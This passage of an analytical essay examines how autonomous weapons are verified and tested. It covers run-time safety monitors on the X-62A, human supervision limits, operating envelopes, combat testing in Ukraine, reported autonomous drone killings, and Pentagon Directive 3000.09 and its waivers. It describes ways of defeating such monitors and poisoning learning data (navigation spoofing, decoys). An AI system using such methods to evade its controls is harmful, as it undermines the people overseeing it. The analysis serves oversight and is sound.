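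In 2017, Katz and colleagues at Stanford University published proofs about networks of 300 neurons that advise an aircraft on avoiding collisions. One proof showed that a network always advised a hard right turn when another aircraft was close and approaching from the left, within stated ranges of distance, angle and speed. By 2026, proof software could check some image networks with millions of adjustable numbers, but mostly for tiny changes to one stored picture. Such a proof might show that a network will still label a particular photograph "tank" if the brightness of each point changes by up to 1%. Turning the camera slightly changes many points by more than that, so the proof would not cover the next photograph of the same tank.

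The runner-up in DARPA's simulated dogfights had about 44,000 neurons, nearly 150 times as many as one of those collision-avoidance networks. In its account of the X-62A flights, quoted by DefenseScoop, the Pentagon says the team worked "in advance of formal verification methods for AI-based autonomy". The team trained the AI to respect safety limits and combat training rules and tested whether it did, but had no proof that it always would.

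A larger theorem prover would not solve the problem of identifying targets. Nobody can define which pictures show a tank in terms of the brightness of each pixel, and a proof that a robot attacks only tanks would need that definition.

"This is a lawful target" is even harder to write as a property. Suppose two identical pictures each show a fighter lying in a ditch with a rifle. One fighter is a lawful target, but the other is not because he is too badly wounded to fight. A program that receives only the picture must give the same answer both times, so it will be wrong about one of them however it is designed. More sensors may separate these two cases, but nobody has agreed on a formula for whether an attack is lawful, which can also depend on who else is nearby, what the attack would achieve and how much harm to civilians would be excessive.

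Provers can still establish some useful properties. They may be able to show that a robot never fires when the classifier's score is below 0.9, never fires more than twice, and never fires after a set time. These limits restrict the consequences of a wrong label, but proving that the robot obeys them doesn't show that the label is right.

A proof also covers only the range of conditions that someone chose to state. Someone could have proved that the Patriot's clock error would not make it lose track of a Scud in the first eight hours of operation, and the designers might well have accepted that proof. Only field experience could show that crews left Patriot batteries running for days.

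### A loitering munition in a box

A *run-time monitor* is a simple, separately checked program that overrides the main controller when the robot is about to break a set limit. For example, a neural network might steer a loitering munition and look for targets, while a monitor keeps the aircraft inside a square search area ten kilometres on each side.

The munition can't stop in mid-air, so the monitor has to turn it before it reaches the border. The radius of a level turn is *V*²/(*g* tan *φ*), where *V* is the speed, *g* is gravitational acceleration and *φ* is the bank angle. At 50 metres per second and a bank of 30 degrees, the radius is 441 metres. A wind of ten metres per second towards the border would carry the munition almost 150 metres farther during the turn. If its navigation could also be off by 50 metres, the monitor should start the turn about 640 metres from the border, and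 a little earlier to allow time to bank.

The monitor can do this without using any information about how the neural network works. It needs only the munition's position, speed and direction, and a model of how the munition turns. Such a small program is much easier to prove correct than the network it checks.

Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested a more refined version on the X-62A. Their monitor keeps a backup manoeuvre ready, a level turn through 180 degrees, and constantly calculates what would happen if the aircraft began it now. The smallest margin that the aircraft would have during the manoeuvre is *h*. The monitor then mixes the pilot's command with the backup command:

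command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command, where λ = e^(−β*h*)

The number β sets how sharply the monitor intervenes. When β*h* is 3, the backup command has a weight of only 5%. Its weight rises to about 50% when β*h* falls to 0.7, and to 100% when no margin is left. Singletary and colleagues cite a theorem that, under this rule, an aircraft that starts with a margin will stay within its limits almost regardless of what the pilot commands. The theorem would also apply if a neural network replaced the pilot.

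The team made five flights in September 2024, covering 14 test points. A human pilot tried to cross a boundary on the map, leave a band between 18,700 and 22,700 feet, and pull more than 4 g, four times the normal force of gravity. The monitor kept the aircraft behind the boundary and above the lowest permitted height each time. In one test, the pilot tried to roll towards the boundary for about 25 seconds, and the aircraft did not cross it.

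The aircraft slightly exceeded the g limit, although the monitor's commands never did. The model treated the aircraft as a single point, left out wind and simplified the response of the controls, which overshot in flight. Near the altitude limits, the aircraft bounced gently up and down as the pilot pushed against the monitor. None of this was dangerous, and a slightly stricter limit would have allowed for the overshoot. But the proof applied only to the model, and it took a flight to find out how far the real aircraft differed from it.

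These flights did not test the monitor with an AI pilot. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* describes a related monitor supervising a neural network, but only in simulation. Kohler reports in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* that the Air Force tested rules for keeping autonomous aircraft within limits set by their users on the X-62A in April 2026.

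The loitering munition's monitor also depends on an accurate position. If the enemy sends false satellite signals that shift the munition's calculated position by five kilometres, the monitor will keep it inside the wrong square. Designers can add a second navigation system that measures the munition's own movements, but this system's position error grows over time. If it drifts by 20 metres a minute, the position will be wrong by 600 metres after half an hour. The monitor could allow for this by shrinking the square during the flight or ending the mission early. Testers need to fly the munition under jamming to find out how fast the error grows.

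Even with perfect navigation, the monitor cannot make the munition choose the right target. If a tank and a bus are both inside the square and the network labels the bus as a tank, an attack on the bus breaks none of the limits. To stop it, the monitor would have to recognise a bus, which would make it another classifier with the same problems as the first. Designers can add cruder limits, such as no attack within 300 metres of a listed hospital, but these will not protect a bus on an open road.

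### When a person has seconds to act

Many armies would add a human supervisor as the last safeguard. Suppose our munition has targeted the bus and its dive will take 12 seconds. The video reaches the operator after one second. She needs three seconds to see that the target is a bus and two more to decide and press the abort button, and her command takes another second to arrive. That leaves five seconds for the munition to pull away, which may be enough.

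If she is watching four munitions and looks at each video for five seconds in turn, each one goes unwatched for 15 seconds at a time, which is longer than the whole dive. A munition may hit the bus before she looks back at its video. If the enemy is jamming the link, her command may never arrive.

Aerial combat leaves even less time. If 1,200 miles per hour was the closing speed of the X-62A and the F-16, they would have covered the last 2,000 feet in just over a second. Kendall argued that the best pilot needs a few tenths of a second to do what an AI can do in a microsecond. People could supervise the AI, he said, but "if you try to intervene, you're going to lose". He was enthusiastic about these aircraft and was talking about winning fights, not preventing mistaken attacks. A slow munition over an empty road may give its operator minutes. But his argument is a problem for anyone who relies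 on a supervisor to correct a fighter's mistakes, because the faster the AI acts, the less time she has to intervene.

A supervisor also has to notice that something is wrong. The Patriot crews had learned to trust their system, and an operator who sees only the label "tank" has no better information than the robot. DARPA has tried to measure this kind of trust by using cockpit sensors in training jets to record pilots' physical responses. It was studying whether pilots would let an AI handle a dogfight while they managed the wider battle. Pilots who trust the AI enough to attend to other things will be slower to catch its errors, but they gain little from having it if they must watch it constantly.

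The X-62A's safety pilots were trained test pilots supervising one aircraft from its cockpit, with their own controls and no jammed radio link. Their record is poor evidence of how well a tired soldier would supervise several drones from a trailer. An army can find that out only by testing ordinary operators in realistic conditions, including long periods in which nothing goes wrong.

### Narrowing the operating envelope

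The most direct way to reduce testing is to restrict when and where the robot may be used, and against what. A robot's *operating envelope* is the stated set of limits on place, time, weather, target type and enemy action within which people may use it. Suppose a robot has 20 operating conditions, each with two possible values, and the army fixes 12 of them, for example by allowing it to operate only by day, in clear weather and over the sea. The number of combinations falls from 1,048,576 to 2^8 = 256. At ten minutes each, testing them all would take a crew less than two days instead of almost 20 years.

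Trying each combination once can miss a fault that appears only occasionally. To show with 95% confidence that the robot fails less than once in 100 trials in *every* combination, the crew would still need 299 clean trials for each of the 256 combinations, or 76,544 in total. Narrowing the envelope also doesn't reduce the 2,995 clean trials needed to show that the overall failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. But it makes it much easier to choose trials that represent the missions the robot will fly, and it makes rules simpler to write and simulators easier to check.

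For this reason, many older weapons were relatively easy to test. If a ship's gun fires only at fast objects heading for the ship, testers don't have to check whether it can recognise a bus. But such a gun is much less useful than a robot that can search a town, so armies want weapons that can operate in a wider range of conditions.

Each condition that designers remove from the tests becomes one that somebody has to maintain in war:

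| Fixed condition | Who or what maintains it | How it may fail |
|---|---|---|
| Inside a marked area | Run-time monitor | The enemy falsifies the navigation signal |
| Before sunset | Clock on board | Smoke makes the scene dark at noon |
| Clear weather | Commander | Fog arrives after launch |
| No civilians nearby | Commander, using recent intelligence | A fishing boat enters the area |
| Only known types of target | Designers and intelligence staff | The enemy changes how its vehicles look |

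Suppose each of the 12 fixed conditions holds on 99% of missions, independently of the others. All 12 then hold on 0.99^12, or about 89%, of missions. On roughly one mission in nine, the robot will be in a situation that the testers deliberately left out. Designers can reduce this risk by having the robot check the conditions itself and go home when one fails. But it may not recognise fog or a fishing boat reliably, and its fallback response can itself be dangerous. When the Navy's drone boats stopped as designed off California in 2025, they became a hazard to other ships.

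Designers can therefore skip much of the field testing if the robot stays within its limits. Monitors can enforce limits on place and time fairly well. Most other limits depend on the commander, who may not know that conditions have changed, and on the enemy, who has good reason to change them. For example, if a robot may attack only at sea, enemy boats can shelter in a harbour. The enemy can also move its guns into a town if the robot may not attack near civilians, which happens fairly often even though it is illegal.

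A commander whose troops are being shelled from a town just outside the permitted square has a reason to move the square, and he can have this done in a few minutes without changing the robot's software. The monitor will keep the robot inside the new square as well as it did inside the old one. But the testers left towns out of their trials, so they cannot tell him how often the robot will attack the wrong people there.

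## Can combat itself serve as the test?

An army already at war can also give a new robot to a few units after a brief check, see how it performs in combat, and correct the design from there. Ukraine and Russia have both developed drones this way, and in autumn 2026 the Pentagon announced a plan that partly relies on it. If the robot picks its own targets, the army accepts that it will learn of the robot's mistakes only after they happen (the first-generation problem) and hopes to correct each one before it happens many times.

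### From the front to the workshop

Ukrainian drone crews often deal directly with the company that makes their drones. After a bad flight, a crew sends the engineers its video and describes what went wrong. The engineers change the software and the crew tries the new version, sometimes within days.

Brave1, a Ukrainian government programme founded in 2023, funds inventors and connects them with military units. One participant built an interceptor to stop the Shahed attack drones that Russia sends against Ukrainian cities. The interceptor went from prototype to combat in less than a year, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Shahed-destroyer drones undergo combat testing in Kharkiv region*. Mykhailo Fedorov, then defence minister, said the technology automates 95% of the interception. This figure doesn't measure the share of Shaheds it destroys. An operator still selects each target, so the interceptor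 isn't a fighting robot.

In July 2025, Brave1 began letting foreign manufacturers test weapons at the front under a scheme called Test in Ukraine. A company sends its weapon, teaches Ukrainian soldiers to use it in online lessons, and waits for their reports. It can learn how the weapon performs under real jamming without sending its own staff to the front. But its engineers depend on what the soldiers record, and may struggle to tell a fault in the weapon from a user's mistake, as happened in the US Army's Mojave exercise.

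Combat video can also be used as training data. Enabled Intelligence, a company in Virginia, has added more than 500,000 hours of drone footage from Ukraine to a library for training military AI, according to InternetUA (2026), a Ukrainian news site. The footage shows vehicles and aircraft in many kinds of weather and terrain. It could help a network recognise a truck in fog, but it can't show how a robot trained on it would behave, because the people who flew those drones chose where to point the cameras.

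### What the hit rates measure

The best-known figures on autonomous guidance come from Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a research institute in Washington. In March 2025 she put the share of Ukrainian drones that hit their targets at 10 to 20% without autonomous navigation and 70 to 80% with it. At the midpoints of those ranges, a crew uses about seven drones per hit without autonomous navigation and about 1.3 with it.

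An improvement is plausible, because a pilot often loses the radio link just before impact, when the drone drops behind trees or nears a jammer. But these ranges are rough and don't come from a controlled comparison. Crews may save the more expensive guided drones for clear weather or targets in the open, which would make the guidance look better than it is.

The figures are also weak evidence about fighting robots, because in most of these attacks a person chose the target and the software only steered. If a pilot mistakes a bus for an army truck and the drone hits it, the guidance has still worked. To judge a robot that chooses its own targets, people would need to know how often it chose wrongly, and neither side in the war has published such a figure.

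### The case for testing in combat

Combat exposes a robot to real jamming and to real enemy soldiers, who are afraid, want to survive, and use tactics that no tester thought of. A few weeks at the front may reveal more about how a drone copes with jamming than the four days in Alaska did.

Combat also makes people correct faults quickly, because a crew whose drones keep crashing has a strong reason to report them. If the Patriot crew at Dhahran had talked to the manufacturer every evening, it might have received the corrected software in time.

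Delaying a weapon to test it can also lead to deaths. Russia launched 68 missiles and more than 350 drones at Ukraine on the night before 6 July 2026, according to Irtafax (2026), another Ukrainian news site. Suppose a new interceptor would save one life every two days. A crew running ten field trials a day would need 300 days to complete the 2,995 failure-free trials that support a failure rate below 1 in 1,000. During that time, 150 people would die who could have been saved by the interceptor. If we count only lives, the army should field it at once unless faults that the trials would have revealed are likely to kill more than 150 people.

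This calculation assumes that the interceptor works. If it doesn't, waiting does no harm and fielding it wastes money. The case for fielding an interceptor early is stronger because it attacks objects in the air, where there are few civilians during a war. The case is much weaker for a robot that searches a town for people to attack, since its faults may kill far more bystanders. The army can also send a few interceptors to the front while a crew keeps testing others at the range.

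### Project Agincourt

On 30 September 2026, US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced Project Agincourt, a one-year effort to bring the military's scattered drone programmes under a new Autonomous Warfare Command. He put Owen West, director of the Defense Innovation Unit, in charge and made Max Strasiser, a Navy SEAL who had led the development of unmanned systems, West's deputy.

West and Strasiser wrote in a letter of 19 October that "competitions, exercises and combat performance will determine which systems scale, and which are cut", according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site. They promised that new systems "will not be declared ready on paper". They also want commanders in the Pacific and Europe to be able to choose different mixes of machines.

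Their memo of 30 November sets the timetable, as reported by Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*:

| Date | What the project must do |
|---|---|
| 4 December 2026 | Send guidance to the armed forces and direct them to create careers in robotics |
| 31 December 2026 | Discuss the new command's legal powers with Congress |
| 7 January 2027 | Nominate a commander |
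| 1 October 2027 | Have the command ready for its first operations |

Most of these deadlines concern organisation, and none is for testing a weapon. The October letter doesn't give a start date for operational testing either. According to the National Law Review, West's office will probably handle developmental testing, while a joint task force handles operational testing, training and deployment. If so, the people who judge whether a robot works will belong to the organisation responsible for deploying it.

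West and Strasiser have not published the measures they will use to compare systems. One clue is the command's mission, which includes "winning the cost exchange", or making the enemy spend more than the United States does. Suppose two models of drone each cost $10,000 per sortie. In 100 sorties, the first destroys 80 enemy vehicles and five civilian ones, while the second destroys 70 enemy vehicles and no civilian ones. The first costs $12,500 per enemy vehicle destroyed and the second about $14,300, so the first wins the competition if the judges count only money and enemy losses. The Pentagon may well intend to count wrongful engagements too, but it has not said how.

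It also can't choose when combat happens. Unless American forces go to war or another country's army uses the machines and shares its results, competitions and exercises will have to decide most of these contests. These events have the same gaps as any other peacetime test.

### Ten drones near Bakhmut

On 10 June 2026, New Scientist reported what it called the first killing of soldiers by fully autonomous drones. The claim came from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, founder of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, at a press event organised by a Ukrainian embassy. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026) notes that the test had taken place two years earlier.

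The Ukrainian news site Glavcom (2026) describes an attack in which ten small quadcopters flew three to five kilometres to a stretch of the front near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar. After about ten minutes, they switched to a mode called "Terminator" and attacked whatever their software recognised in a set area. The operators received no video and could not intervene. Piloted drones then inspected the area and found several dead soldiers and one destroyed truck.

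There is no recording of the attack, so the claim that the drones killed these soldiers depends on what the piloted drones found afterwards. The claim may be correct, but artillery and ordinary drones were constantly hitting men and vehicles near Bakhmut. If nobody had filmed the same ground just before the attack, some of the dead may already have been there. The date is also a little uncertain, because Glavcom places the test during a Ukrainian counteroffensive, but the large one around Bakhmut was in 2023, three years before the report.

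Kokhanovskyy also has a commercial reason to make such drones sound effective. In Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers*, he says, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead." Small Wars Journal (2026) reports that he is now building a battery of 64 autonomous interceptors that needs a person only at the last step.

Even if every detail is true, the test shows almost nothing about whether the drones could tell a lawful target from an unlawful one. They were set to attack everything they recognised, so hitting a wounded soldier or a medic would have counted as a success. The test mainly measured whether they could find and hit things without a pilot. Seeing the bodies later wouldn't have shown whether any of the men had been trying to surrender.

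Kokhanovskyy said Ukraine had not used the technology on a large scale because the defence ministry bans full autonomy in the last stage of an attack, though officials were discussing looser rules with manufacturers. Major Danylo Polozhukhno, whose drone regiment had no part in the test, told New Scientist that his unit always keeps an operator in control.

### A petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

The evidence for the second case is better. On 1 July 2026, Serhii Beskrestnov, a radio expert who advises Ukraine's defence minister, reported an unusual Molniya, a cheap Russian attack drone made of materials such as plywood and foam. TSN (2026), a Ukrainian news service, quotes him as saying it carried a camera and a computer but no antenna for an operator's commands. Two days later, he warned that Russia was using such drones in large numbers in Zaporizhzhia (24 Kanal, 2026). He told the public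 that drone detectors, which listen for radio signals, would no longer protect them.

On 6 July, drones attacked petrol stations in the city. That evening, RegioNews (2026) reported that two people had died and nine were wounded at one station, but did not mention AI. A third person died later. The claim that the drone had been autonomous became widely known seven weeks after the attack, when The New York Times published the findings of Ukrainian officers, drone experts and forensic investigators.

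Investigators believe that Russian operators sent the drone to the petrol station and that its software then chose what to hit there. Meduza (2026), a Russian news site based abroad, summarises their evidence. The drone flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. Inside the drones, investigators found Nvidia Jetson Orin computers, which cost a few hundred dollars. The data on the computers weren't encrypted, so they could see the stored pictures of terrain and the code listing the kinds of object that the software had learned to attack.

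| Evidence | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| No antenna and no radio signals | Nobody steered the drone at the end | Whether it chose a target or flew to a fixed point |
| A small AI computer | The drone could run image recognition | Whether the software chose a target on this flight |
| Stored pictures of terrain | It could find its way without satellite signals | Whether it also searched for targets |
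| A list of object types in the code | Engineers had trained it to attack such objects | Which object, if any, it had chosen on 6 July |

Together these make autonomous targeting the most likely explanation. But the computers that reporters photographed were in two other drones, and Meduza points out that the New York Times article does not show the wreckage of the one that killed the three people. Nvidia confirmed that the photographs showed its Jetson Orin, but this does not establish what the software did with it. The investigators also work for a country at war with Russia. That is no reason to dismiss them, but it would be useful if someone independent could examine the code.

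The software doesn't seem to have mistaken people for a target. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*, the drone failed to clear an apartment building, hit a wall, and exploded near people sheltering below. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* adds that the software had reportedly learned to recognise propane tanks. If both accounts are right, people chose to attack a civilian petrol station, and the drone killed three civilians because it steered badly, as an old cruise missile could have done. Bondar called it the first documented case of a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting killing civilians, but that describes the type of drone, not the cause of the crash.

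According to Digi24's *O dronă rusă de tip „Molniya”, utilizată în atacul asupra Ucrainei*, Beskrestnov says autonomous target selection is in the early stages of combat testing in Ukraine and Russia. Ukraine says Russia has been testing autonomous drones in Zaporizhzhia since May. Fedorov has said Ukraine tested its own system against fuel stores and military equipment in Crimea, and nobody has reported deaths from those attacks.

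### Sixty sorties seen, forty missing

A crew can usually inspect the wreck after a test on a range, but at the front, a robot that loses its link or never had one may not come back. Its crew may then not know whether it hit a tank, a bus or an empty field.

Suppose an army sends out 100 robots. Observers see what happened to 60 of them, and none of those attacked the wrong target. The other 40 vanish. They may all have crashed or been shot down before attacking anything, or they may all have attacked the wrong targets. So the share of the 100 robots that attacked the wrong target could be anywhere from 0% to 40%.

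An officer who leaves out the missing robots would reach a very different answer. By the usual calculation, 60 trials without a failure give 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 4.9%. That figure applies to the whole group only if the missing robots behaved like the observed ones, and there is good reason to doubt that they did. Heavy jamming cuts the video link and may also confuse the robot's navigation, so the flights nobody sees may be the ones most likely to go wrong.

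More flights don't narrow the range. If the army sends out 10,000 robots, loses sight of 4,000 and sees no wrong attacks by the others, the rate of wrong attacks could still be anywhere from 0% to 40%. To narrow it, the army has to find out what happened to the missing robots. It can have a second drone follow and film them, or fit them with recorders that transmit after the attack. If it traces 3,000 of the 4,000 and finds that none attacked wrongly, the rate can be at most 10%. Tracing costs money and may give away a position, and the robots that are easiest to trace are probably not representative of the rest.

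Missing data can also distort a comparison between two designs. Suppose one robot has a good video link, and observers see 95 of its 100 sorties, including two in which it attacked the wrong target. Its rival has a poor link, and observers see only 50 of its 100 sorties, none of which included such an attack. The rival has the better observed record, but it could have attacked the wrong target in up to 50% of its sorties, compared with at most 7% for the first robot.

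Even a sortie that somebody watched may be recorded wrongly. The video often shows a vehicle growing larger and then cuts out, so the crew may not know who was inside or whether the warhead exploded. Crews also have reasons to report successes. Ukrainian units earn points for hits they can confirm on video, and spend them on drones and other equipment through an online market run by Brave1. Requiring video makes it harder to invent a hit, but the points give crews a reason to look for footage of a destroyed tank and no reason to look for footage of a bus they hit by mistake.

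The enemy may learn more from a lost robot than its makers do. Ukrainian investigators recovered readable targeting code from several Russian drones that failed to explode around Zaporizhzhia. Tom's Hardware reports that the city now protects its propane tanks with plastic sheets propped at odd angles to confuse image recognition. Any hit rate that Russia measured there in June may therefore be out of date. Russian engineers can retrain the software to recognize the disguised tanks, but strictly speaking, none of the earlier trials tested the new version.

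Homeland Security News Wire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* warns that enemies may also use camouflage and deception to distort the combat data from which a weapon learns. For example, soldiers who know that a robot keeps learning could leave worthless decoys in the open for weeks and let it destroy them. The robot might then learn to prefer decoys to real vehicles, even as its recorded hit rate rose. The article adds that the drones near Bakhmut and the one in Zaporizhzhia were not yet updating themselves from combat data.

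Combat is therefore a good way to find faults that the crew can see, such as a drone that crashes whenever jamming starts. But it is unreliable for measuring how often a robot attacks the wrong target, unless the army pays to track its robots and count their mistakes as carefully as their hits.

### Bystanders in someone else's experiment

Volunteers in a medical trial are told the risks and can refuse to take part, but people who live near the front have no such choice when an army uses combat to find out whether its robot can recognise a bus. They also get little in return, because engineers use what they learn from an accident to protect people in later attacks, not those who were hurt.

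Armies that favour combat testing can reply that people under fire never consent to the weapons used against them. Unguided artillery has killed many civilians, and soldiers have often fired old or badly stored shells that nobody had tested for years. If banning a robot that attacks only vehicles would lead an army to shell a village instead, the robot may be safer for the villagers even though it has had few trials.

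This reply is strong where the robot replaces something worse. But the army has to know that the robot is safer, which is what the experiment is supposed to find out. Suppose the old rockets hit civilians on 3% of launches. After the 100 sorties above, the army can't claim that the robot does better, because its rate may be 0% or 40%. Gunners can also measure on a range how widely a shell scatters and keep their fire that far from a school, but they can't set a similar safe distance for a robot until they know what it mistakes for a target.

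Emergency medicine has a similar problem, because doctors sometimes need to test a treatment on unconscious patients who can't consent. American rules allow this only if existing treatments are unproven or unsatisfactory, the patient may benefit directly, and an independent board has approved the trial. An interceptor tested over Kharkiv comes fairly close to meeting the first two conditions. Its debris may fall on people in the city, but the Shaheds would have hit those same people. The people beside the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia could gain nothing from the Russian drone, and attacking them would have been wrong however well Russia had tested it.

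The hardest cases are in between, such as a Ukrainian robot searching for Russian troops in an occupied village. The villagers may want the troops gone but not want to be the first civilians the robot is used around. The army can't ask them, but it can try the robot on isolated trenches first, send a second drone to film each attack, and decide beforehand how many mistakes it will accept before it stops using the robot.

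## Who decides how much testing is required, and who can waive it?

An army sets its own testing standard when it decides beforehand how many mistakes it will accept. Most armed forces do this for their own weapons, and no outside body can overrule them. The United States has published unusually detailed rules, mainly in Directive 3000.09, a Pentagon policy from 2012 that was reissued in January 2023. Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the original, describes the new version in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* as the first major update. The Pentagon can change the directive without a vote in Congress because it is an internal policy.

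### How much confidence is sufficient?

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the current text of the directive, requires "rigorous" verification and validation and realistic developmental and operational testing. Together with training and doctrine, these must provide "sufficient confidence" on three points:

- The weapon works as anticipated in realistic surroundings against adversaries who adapt to it.
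- It finishes its attacks within the time and area that the commander intended, or else stops or asks the operator.
- It is robust enough to keep failures rare and their consequences small.

The directive doesn't attach a number to "sufficient", so a team with 30 clean trials and a team with 3,000 could both claim to comply, even though a robot that passes 30 trials could still fail almost one time in ten. The under secretary for research is supposed to oversee work on minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, but the directive contains none. Its glossary defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still carrying out the mission. That is sensible, because any robot that fires carries some risk of attacking the wrong target, but somebody still has to decide how much risk is acceptable.

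Testing on a range also can't fully satisfy the first point, because testers can't include tactics that an enemy will invent after facing the robot.

Other requirements are more concrete. Testers must look for emergent behaviour and confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram an AI-based weapon using new data. When the software changes after the first operational test, testers must check that the critical safety features still work. If the change adds a new *operating state*, such as a mode for hunting in groups, the director of operational testing can order further tests of that state. A change in how the robot switches between states may call for a new operational test of the whole system. These rules partly address the problem that every update creates an untested system, though checking the safety features requires far fewer trials than measuring the failure rate again.

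### Which robots need senior approval

Some weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The third official is the under secretary for research in the first review and the under secretary for acquisition in the second.

At the first review, the officials check that there is a plan to test the weapon to a standard that fits the harm it could do. At the second, they check that testers have assessed it under realistic conditions, including possible enemy action, and that engineers can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour that appears later. An approved weapon must repeat both reviews if its algorithms, targets, surroundings or expected enemy countermeasures change so much that the old approval no longer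 covers it.

The directive exempts several kinds of weapon from these reviews. The table applies its rules to some imagined machines.

| Machine | Senior review? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Drone that homes on a truck its pilot selected | No | It is semi-autonomous |
| Supervised ship's gun that shoots down missiles | No | It defends a crewed ship against objects |
| Supervised gun that protects an uncrewed boat from drones | No | It defends a deployed uncrewed vessel against objects |
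| Device that automatically jams enemy drones | No | It uses non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment |
| Sentry gun that fires by itself at people near a base | Yes | The defensive exemptions cover only attacks on equipment |
| Loitering munition that searches for tanks by itself | Yes | It attacks rather than defends |

All the weapons in the table that are exempt from the extra review still have to meet the directive's testing requirements. Exempting defensive guns is reasonable because they operate in a narrow range of conditions. But a Patriot battery in automatic mode would probably also be exempt, since its users intend it to attack objects that threaten people on the ground. In 2003, Patriots hit two crewed allied aircraft.

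### Urgent military need

Any of the four officials who conduct the reviews may ask the deputy secretary of defense for a waiver in cases of "urgent military need". The directive doesn't define that phrase or specify how long a waiver lasts.

The waiver covers the senior review but not testing or legal review, which the directive requires in separate sections. On paper, a robot with a waiver must still go through rigorous and realistic tests and a legal review. But the waiver removes the check by officials outside the service that wants the robot. Suppose the Army needs a new attack drone within a month and its testers run 30 trials. With a waiver, the Army can decide that 30 trials were enough without the agreement of the three officials.

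Very little is known about how the Pentagon has used the review or the waiver. In 2019 a spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had been "required to undergo" the senior review. Breaking Defense (2023) pointed out that this could mean either that no proposed weapon had met the conditions for a review or that any weapon that did had received a waiver. When a Pentagon official was asked in January 2023 whether any weapon had gone through the review, he said he could not comment on individual systems (Human Rights Watch 2023).

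More weapons may need the review soon. The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report. In a new chapter on the future, the Pentagon writes that the speed of war "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". A Pentagon official responded that its AI does not currently select or strike targets autonomously. If that is right, officials have had little occasion to use the review, and their first serious use of it would come just as demand for such weapons grows.

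### The update ordered in June 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days (by 3 September) and review it every year after that. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December, so the 2023 text is still the best guide to its rules.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gives reasons to expect both faster fielding and more testing. It tells national security agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" of AI, but it also requires AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, with testing to confirm that it works. It gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days to submit standard testing methods for review, and it calls for plans for an AI test range.

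Its definition of robustness is surprisingly demanding, because a system must keep up its performance in a variety of circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions". Taken literally, this would require testers to try a robot outside its operating envelope, for instance by flying a munition meant for the open sea over a harbour full of fishing boats. Such tests would be very useful, because commanders and enemies push robots outside their limits. But the tests would also undo much of what designers save by keeping the envelope narrow.

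The memorandum also limits manufacturers' control by requiring agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system that troops depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an Associated Press report published by Broadband Breakfast, describes a dispute with the AI company Anthropic as part of the background. Anthropic wanted its contract to guarantee that the military would not use its technology in fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Hegseth insisted that the company allow any use the Pentagon considered lawful, and the dispute went to court. Under Hegseth's position, a manufacturer could warn the Pentagon about a use but could not forbid it, even though the manufacturer may know more than anyone about where its software fails.

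### Fewer independent testers

Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983, partly because M16 rifles had jammed in Vietnam and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun had failed its tests. The military services still run most operational tests. The office approves their plans for major programmes, judges the results independently and reports to the defense secretary and Congress.

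On 27 May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to drop functions that were redundant or not required by law. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that he expected to save $300 million a year and deploy weapons faster. His order cut the authorised civilian posts from 126, of which 106 were filled, to 30 and ended contractor support. The number of posts later rose to 45.

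The office's oversight list shrank too. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) shows 265 programmes on the list in fiscal year 2024 and 173 in 2025, a net fall of 92. The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, counts 99 removals in *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops*. Both figures could be right if the office also added seven programmes.

According to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026), some programmes left the list because they had finished testing, merged or ended, and others because the office decided it no longer needed to oversee them. The shorter list therefore doesn't necessarily mean that dangerous weapons escaped scrutiny. But staff numbers fell much faster than the number of programmes. Before the cuts there were about two programmes for each authorised civilian post. The ratio rose to almost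 six when there were 30 posts, and is nearly four now that there are 45.

The remaining staff told GAO that they had taken on more programmes, programmes in fields they didn't know well, or both. One of the gaps was in electronic warfare, which includes jamming. That is a serious gap when judging drones, given how AV's and Dragoon's drones performed under jamming in Alaska. The office also lost access to test data for about two months because a contractor, the Institute for Defense Analyses, managed the database. GAO concluded that the cuts reduced the office's capacity to oversee testing, but it did not identify any faulty weapon that had reached troops as a result.

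Many new drones may never get on the test office's oversight list. The Pentagon has a fast route for buying weapons, the *middle tier of acquisition*, that skips some of the usual steps. In February 2026, the test office oversaw only 15 of roughly 110 programmes on this route. Its staff warned GAO that the services could use the route to avoid some operational and live-fire testing. Directive 3000.09's testing rules apply to autonomous weapons whichever route the services use, but the directive has the test office evaluate only the weapons it oversees. For the rest, the service that wants a robot may be the only one judging whether the robot's tests were good enough.

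### The argument over speed

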